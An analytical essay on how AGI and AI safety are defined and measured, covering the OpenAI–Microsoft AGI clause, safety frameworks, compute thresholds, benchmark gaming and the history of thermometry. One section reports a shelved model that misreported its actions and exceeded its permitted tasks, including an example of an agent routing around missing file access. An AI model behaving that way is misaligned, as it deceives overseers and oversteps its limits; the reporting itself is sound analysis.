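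Nobody can divide the 20-year gap between Metaculus's "first general" date and the institute's in this way, because both the wording and the forecasters differ. The model car makes the Metaculus definition harder to meet, and "every occupation" does the same for the institute's. A comparison from 2022 suggests that differences of opinion account for a good part of the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition that year gave only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. But ChatGPT had not yet appeared, and those forecasters might give a much earlier date now. The institute could easily separate the effect of wording from that of opinion by putting the Metaculus question to half of its panel.

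### The AGI clause

When two forecasters mean different things by AGI, the result is mostly confusion, but OpenAI and Microsoft made commercial rights depend on the word. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI. The only public definition, in OpenAI's charter, relied on the phrase "most economically valuable work" and gave no way to measure it.

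OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed to define AGI by profit, which is easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes reports of an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

This is a poor measure of intelligence, since profit depends on prices and rivals. If five companies built equally capable systems and competed until none made much money, none would have AGI by this test. But auditors can check profits, and the figure marked the point at which the investors would have received what OpenAI had promised them, which is arguably what Microsoft needed the clause to protect. Still, the reported test was the *ability* to generate the profits, so anyone who invoked it before the money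 arrived would have been relying on a forecast.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise lapse in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they wanted an independent panel. Microsoft did not say who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply.

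The panel never had to rule. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both interpret the new terms as the end of the clause. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), neither the panel nor any formal duty to announce AGI remains.

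That September, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but by then no payment to Microsoft depended on whether he was right. The companies had tried a vague definition, a profit figure and a panel of judges before choosing a date and a cap, which they could apply without deciding what counts as intelligence.

### How companies turn danger into categories

AI developers can't use a date as a stand-in for danger in the same way, because they want their precautions to depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divide dangerous capability into levels and attach safeguards to each. The table summarises the thresholds in the 2025 versions.

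| Area | OpenAI, "High" | OpenAI, "Critical" | Anthropic's lower threshold | Anthropic's higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work itself | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme |
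| AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capability |

In OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI describes the severe harm it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The categories are closer to measures of capability than of risk, because they cover what a model could contribute to such harm but leave out how likely anyone is to use it that way.

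Each threshold contains a word that someone has to interpret, such as "significantly" or "novice". At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Outside testers contribute results, but under these policies the company that wants to sell the model also decides which category it belongs in.

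Tests can't fully establish that a model is below the weapons threshold, so Anthropic and OpenAI began taking precautions before they were certain a model had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't concluded that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

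A developer that says it "cannot rule out" that its model could give serious help with weapons is describing the limits of its evidence. The model may have come close to the threshold in a demanding test, or it may have passed every easy test when nobody had built a harder one. A developer can also reach this conclusion about an unchanged model if a new study shows that its old tests were unreliable. The statement therefore gives readers little idea whether the chance is 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

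Requiring safeguards until a developer shows that a danger is absent is sensible when leaving out needed safeguards would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. If safeguards would prevent a harm 100 times as great as the burden they impose, they are worth having whenever the probability of that harm is above 1 per cent. The rule also gives the developer a reason to run better tests, since it needs good evidence to avoid the safeguards. Without outside scrutiny, though, a company can accept weaker evidence instead. Anthropic assessed its AI research threshold partly by asking its own staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague.

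### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns raised by internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

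According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was better at finishing complex work and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete. The two results are probably connected. Suppose an agent repairing a program finds that it lacks access to a file. If it stops and asks, a tester may mark it down for laziness. If it finds another way to the file, it may finish the job by exceeding its permission. Jain told the newspaper that the right balance is hard to find.

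OpenAI could make this decision without a definition of safety because it had named two kinds of behaviour and compared a new model with an old one on them. It acted when the new model did worse. OpenAI also had something to lose by cancelling a launch shortly before a developer conference, so the decision is hard to dismiss as publicity. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and the reports don't give a figure for how far the model fell short. Another company with the same results could have released the model and called it safe enough.

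### Proxies that a court can check

Legislators who don't want to rely on a company's judgement need something that outsiders can verify. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed test for this, so the Act presumes that a model meets this description if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

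A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 150 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it needs about 0.9 × 10²⁵ and falls below, though users might hardly notice the difference between the two models.

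Training compute doesn't directly measure danger. A model can become more capable by reasoning for longer when people use it, without any increase in its training compute. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a model trained with eight times the threshold can be matched three years later by one trained with just the threshold amount. The Act partly accounts for these problems, since a developer may argue that its model is an exception and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

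California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ is above the European threshold but below California's. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

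A court can count deaths and dollars only after an incident, so someone still has to estimate a probability beforehand to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material." The definition also excludes harm that doesn't come from a "single incident." If a medical program gave fatal advice to 1,000 patients in separate cases, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe, even though the total is 20 times the number in the definition. The legislature chose to regulate disasters here and leave scattered harm to other laws.

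### When people have a reason to change the number

Any proxy is most reliable when nobody has a reason to interfere with it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where the past relation between interest rates and the money supply failed after the authorities used it to set policy. People now usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

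In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' test scores taught the answers to particular questions. Goodhart's law can apply even if everyone is honest, because a relation that held under one policy may not hold under another. Under Campbell's law, people will also cheat, and the teaching itself will get worse.

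Both effects appeared on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release.

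Testing many variants and picking the top score inflates the result, even without tuning. If 27 equally good variants each have a chance error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average. Votes were a fair guide to which models people found useful while developers mostly tried to build useful models, but they became a worse guide once a developer could build a separate model to win votes.

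The same problem faces a new proposal to limit intelligence itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then:

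log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*pᵢ*)

Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's measure, and that later models with new skills in mathematics and cybersecurity scored under 0.8. If those figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave the right token rose from 37 to about 45 per cent.

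Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable, and perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence. Most importantly, step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

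That last weakness matters much more for a limit than for a chart. A company that has reached the agreed perplexity can keep improving its model by training it to reason for longer, without breaking the rule. It could also change its training data so that the model predicts the test text a little worse and everything else just as well. Perplexity tracked capability in the past, but no developer then had a reason to break the link, so the past record doesn't show that it would hold under a limit. Pachocki may have meant "and other measurements" to cover this gap, but neither he nor OpenAI has proposed a first limit.

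### Why a crude line may still be the better one

Despite these objections, a measurable term may still work better in a rule than the right concept. A speed limit is a poor definition of dangerous driving, since some people drive safely above it and others drive dangerously below it in fog. But drivers know in advance what it forbids, and the police can prove a violation. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule takes more work to write, while a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" takes more work each time someone applies it.

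Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A law against releasing "dangerous models" covers exactly those 10, but if regulators can prove the danger before release in only half the cases, it stops 5. A compute threshold that covers 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, catches those 8, though regulators must also examine 12 harmless models. But if developers then redesign 4 of the 8 to fall below the threshold, it catches only 4. The case for a crude threshold like this therefore depends on how easily people can avoid it and on whether someone has the authority to change it.

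Whether a compute threshold is a good rule also depends on what happens to developers who cross it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it. They think regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Her objection is strong against a fixed number that settles how a model is regulated, but weaker against a presumption that a developer can rebut, because a mistake there only leads to some paperwork.

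Competing companies have another reason to prefer a limit that others can check. OpenAI argues that cautious laboratories need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and reports that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops because its own experts feel uneasy can't show a rival where to stop. Perplexity could in principle provide a shared limit, but Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and OpenAI has not proposed who would check the scores. Until developers agree on common test data and let outsiders run the test, a perplexity limit will be harder to enforce than a compute threshold.

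## Whether measurement needs an agreed definition

A law can work with a crude proxy, but someone who says that AI is becoming more intelligent or safer is claiming more than that a proxy has moved. A sceptic can object that nobody is in a position to make that claim:

1. If nobody can define something, nobody can measure it.
2. If nobody can measure it, nobody can track progress in it.
3. People have no agreed definition of intelligence or of safety.
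4. So nobody can track progress in either.

The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, argues in its chapter *Intelligence* that measuring intelligence requires an agreed definition. It compares undefined intelligence to a report that something "moved 5", which could mean five metres or five feet, and says that nobody could enforce a speed limit with such reports. But that report is ambiguous because it lacks a unit, and police who agree on miles and hours can enforce a speed limit without agreeing on how to define distance and time.

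The argument also has a gap, because step 1 is about things nobody can define and step 3 is about things people define differently. A tester who says what she means by "safe" can try to measure that, even if other people define the word differently. To reach its conclusion, the argument would have to assume in step 1 that measuring something requires a definition everyone accepts. Philosophers have no such definition of measurement itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the description most of them accept also fits some ordinary perception, which few people would call measuring.

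### How people measured temperature before they could define it

The history of temperature is the best-known evidence against the stronger version of step 1. As Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), people used thermometers for well over a century before William Thomson gave temperature a theoretical definition in 1848. Thomson later became Lord Kelvin, whom the Atlas quotes as saying that knowledge is meagre until you can express it in numbers.

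To make a simple thermometer, you mark the liquid's level in freezing water and in boiling water, then divide the distance into 100 equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, but different liquids give different readings. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

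To infer reasoning ability from a benchmark score, AI testers need to know how the score changes with the ability. They could check that directly only if they already had another way to measure the ability. This is an instance of what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault began judging types of thermometer by their consistency instead of trying to establish which thermometer was true. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right. William Thomson's later gas experiments with James Joule let physicists correct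 the air thermometer using thermodynamic theory.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from beliefs they can't fully justify, use them to get results, and then use the results to correct the beliefs. Mapping Ignorance emphasises that physicists never had a final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of furnaces too hot for ordinary thermometers by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, judged that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the rivals' "main strength was in their agreement with each other".

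### Where the comparison breaks down

Measurement can therefore begin without an agreed definition, but tests of AI may not succeed as thermometers did. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave different numbers, but they agreed on which of two baths was hotter, except near freezing, where water contracts as it warms. Capability benchmarks agree fairly well on which of two models is better, but safety benchmarks often don't agree on which is safer. The four agent-safety benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues compared agreed no better than chance. A fairer equivalent of Regnault's test would be to have several teams write prompts to one specification, use different judges, and check whether each model gets the same score every time. Different scores would be a reason to distrust the specification before arguing about whether it captures safety.

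Unlike "hot", "intelligent" and "safe" are also words of praise. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for assuming that general intelligence is extraordinarily valuable, although its value over evolutionary time is unproven. A physicist could replace a mercury thermometer with an air thermometer without giving up anything he valued. Someone who thinks a safe model must help worried patients can't so easily accept a definition of safety based on refusals, so people keep contesting such words.

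*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper, makes a similar point about quality of life. It accepts much of Chang's account but argues that people can't standardise the meaning of quality of life the way they can with temperature. For example, someone who has lost the use of her legs may change her mind about what makes a life good, and the same answer on a questionnaire would then mean something different from before.

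Contested things may still be measurable despite this objection. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that social scientists have been measuring ideology, democracy and media bias for more than fifty years. These social scientists have had to say which meaning they are measuring, and other people can still reject their choice. More data might improve a measure of democracy based on fair elections, but it won't settle how much weight elections should have relative to a free press.

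The most serious problem with the comparison to thermometry is that AI developers respond to tests. A cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures, but a physicist can calculate and correct for the effect. Regnault could also rely on mercury to expand the same way after he published his results. AI developers can train a model on whatever a benchmark rewards, so testers who rely on epistemic iteration have to repeat old checks as well as add new ones.

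### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has a different objection, which agreeing on a definition wouldn't resolve. He argues that measuring something means finding how many times greater it is than a unit of the same kind, which is possible only if it is a quantity. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. Whether intelligence is a quantity is a scientific question, and Michell accuses psychologists of assuming that it is without testing it. He thinks Stevens's broad definition of measurement, under which any rule for assigning numerals counts, helped them overlook the question. The philosopher Mariam Thalos likewise distinguishes showing that something is measurable on a given scale from showing that a particular result is correct.

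The assumption can be tested, at least partly. If a model's success depends only on its capability minus the test's difficulty, as in the simplest version of item response theory, then every test must rank the models in the same order. The invented systems A and B don't meet that condition, because one is better at olympiad problems and the other at textbook exercises. The models in the next table do meet it, but a single quantity still can't explain their results.

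| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middling model | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Strong model | 40% | 80% | 90% |

The middling model does better on the hard test (30 per cent) than the weak model does on the medium test (20 per cent), so the gap in ability between the weak and middling models must be larger than the gap in difficulty between the medium and hard tests. The strong model does better on the medium test (80 per cent) than the middling model does on the easy test (70 per cent), so the gap between the middling and strong models must be larger than the gap between the easy and medium tests. Added together, these results imply that the gap between the weak and strong models is larger than the gap between the easy and hard tests. The strong model should then do better on the hard test than the weak model does on the easy test, but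 the strong model scores 40 per cent and the weak model scores 60 per cent.

With real models, a tester would also have to allow for chance errors. Few people who publish AI indices report such a check, so Michell's complaint seems to apply to them too. The complaint is an objection to saying that intelligence rose by ten points, but not to ranking models or counting the problems they solve.

### Rewriting "model B is safer than model A"

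People who want to keep making claims about progress can agree on one definition, report separate scores instead of a total, specify the claim and gather evidence for it, or stop using the disputed word. To compare the drawbacks of these options, suppose testers give two models three kinds of task, with 1,000 tasks of each kind.

| Failures per 1,000 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 20 |
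| Harmless requests refused | 30 | 80 |
| Medical answers containing a dangerous error | 12 | 6 |

If everyone agreed that safety means not answering harmful requests, B would be safer than A, because it answered 20 harmful requests and A answered 50. If they agreed instead to count every failure equally, A would be safer, with 92 failures to B's 106. An agreed definition makes results comparable and gives courts a standard to apply. But it settles the dispute in favour of whoever wrote it, and people who wanted the other definition will keep using their own.

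Attempts to settle the definition of intelligence have mostly produced more definitions. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) offers a shared criterion for people and machines: the solver itself, rather than its files or notes, must carry earlier work forward. That excludes the scratchpads that OpenAI's president counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues model general intelligence on an educated adult, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) replies that a definition centred on humans isn't general.

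A precise definition can also lead researchers to measure something other than what they intended. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines adaptive intelligence by how few settings a person has to choose for a system that still performs well on varied tasks. Anyone can count settings, but a system that needed none could still be worse at learning than one that needed fifty.

### A procedure for judging claims of AGI

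A June 2026 paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), tries to make the choice between definitions of AGI more open. It rates definitions on five criteria by how well they would let independent judges reach a public verdict, not by whether they are true. It doesn't add the ratings into a total.

| Definition | Supplies a test | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
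|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

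A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system has met it, who gains from that verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition.

Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that the AI systems of 2023 to 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first definition in the table could support the claim, and only if people accepted the choice of tasks. He argues that the claim takes the "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues' much stricter standard. This result is useful because it shows what the two sides would have to argue about.

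The procedure is less helpful for choosing between definitions. The last two have identical ratings, although they measure different things and could give different results for the same system. The ratings are also open to dispute. Aguilera Briones gives the ten abilities full marks for supplying a test and counts disagreements about memory conditions against the definition's stability. Another rater could say that the test isn't settled while testers disagree about whether a scratchpad counts as memory. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent raters would agree.

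Aguilera Briones's strongest point is about who sets the definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, and that each company's definition tends to reflect what its own best model can do. Aguilera Briones adds that most countries adopt thresholds that others wrote. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 per cent of its investment in AI. A government that accepts a foreign index of "AI readiness" may start spending on whatever raises its ranking. He wants such countries to be able to contest a definition and refuse changes to it, but warns that a national ministry or company could take control of the definition just as a foreign one could.

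He also limits his claim, which weakens the sceptic's argument. A contract that depends on AGI needs a definition of it, but research on deceptive behaviour or on supervising AI systems can go ahead without one.

### Reporting a profile

A profile reports each result separately, so nobody has to decide how to combine them into a total. A safety profile might say, "B answers fewer harmful requests than A but refuses more harmless ones, and it made fewer dangerous medical errors in this sample." B didn't do better on all three, so readers have to weigh the results themselves. That suits a hospital that knows its patients, but a parent choosing an app may not know how to weigh them.

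Someone still has to choose the rows, and a danger that has no row is easy to forget. The Atlas recommends a two-number profile for general intelligence, such as "outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks". The second number requires a list of all cognitive tasks and a rule for counting them, so people who disagree about what intelligence includes will disagree about the list. The Atlas puts chess at roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks, which implies about 10,000 tasks if chess counts as one. A good translator covers more of the list if translating from French and translating from Spanish count as separate tasks than if they count as one.

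### Specifying the claim

Wallach and colleagues want testers to narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition before designing a test. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A tester chooses the groups, lists patterns of language such as comparing a group to animals, and defines the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. After that, the tester decides whether linguists, members of the groups or paid online workers will count them.

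Keeping the steps separate makes it easier to find a mistake. If disabled people point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational", the definition needs to change. If a bug leaves one pattern out of the total, only the instrument needs fixing. People who can't read the code can still object to the list. Wallach and colleagues think many AI benchmarks go straight from a broad concept to a test, so outsiders can object only to the test itself.

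Salaudeen and colleagues think it is impractical to build a new test for every claim, so they start with existing results and ask which claims those results can support.

On either approach, "B is safer than A" might become "When adults ask the clinic's app in English about doses of common medicines, B gives fewer answers that could injure them than A does." The results in the table don't yet support this. The gap of 6 errors is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. If the same rates held over 10,000 suitable questions, with 60 errors against 120, the gap would be about 4.5 times its standard error. The tester would also have to show that the questions resemble what patients ask, that pharmacists agree on which answers are dangerous, and ideally that clinics using B see fewer overdoses.

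This is the best supported of the rewritten claims, and it takes the most resources to establish. It doesn't cover teenagers, other languages or fraud, and a clinic that uses the model differently would have to check the claim again. Wallach and colleagues admit that getting AI researchers to work this way will be hard. They propose that users and affected groups help define the concept, but someone has to choose whom to invite and what to do when they disagree.

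### Dropping the word

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should stop organising their work around AGI. One reason they give is that sharing a term creates an illusion of agreement. Another is what they call generality debt, which builds up when people rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including a variety of tasks, a variety of data, and performance that surprises people. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them.

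They concede that they can't rule out fixing these problems with a better definition. But they think people want AGI as a goal because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word's cultural significance encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes a harsher description of AGI as "purely a marketing term".

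Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue persuasively against AGI as a research goal, but the field would still rely on contested concepts if it dropped the word. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, and the proposal relies on democratic debate to deal with this disagreement.

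Without the word "safer", the claim about the two models becomes "B answered 20 of these 1,000 harmful requests and A answered 50." Anyone with the prompts and the scoring rule can check this, and it doesn't imply that B is better in other ways. But most people would then ask whether B is safe, and if the testers won't answer, someone selling the model probably will.

Without the word "safe", the public would also lose a way to complain. Suppose B passes every published test and then persuades a lonely teenager to stop seeing his friends. His parents can say the model wasn't safe, even if no test covered what happened. A company that reported only refusal rates could reply that all its published figures were correct. There is a better case for retiring "AGI", which few people outside the industry would miss because hardly anyone used it to ask for protection.
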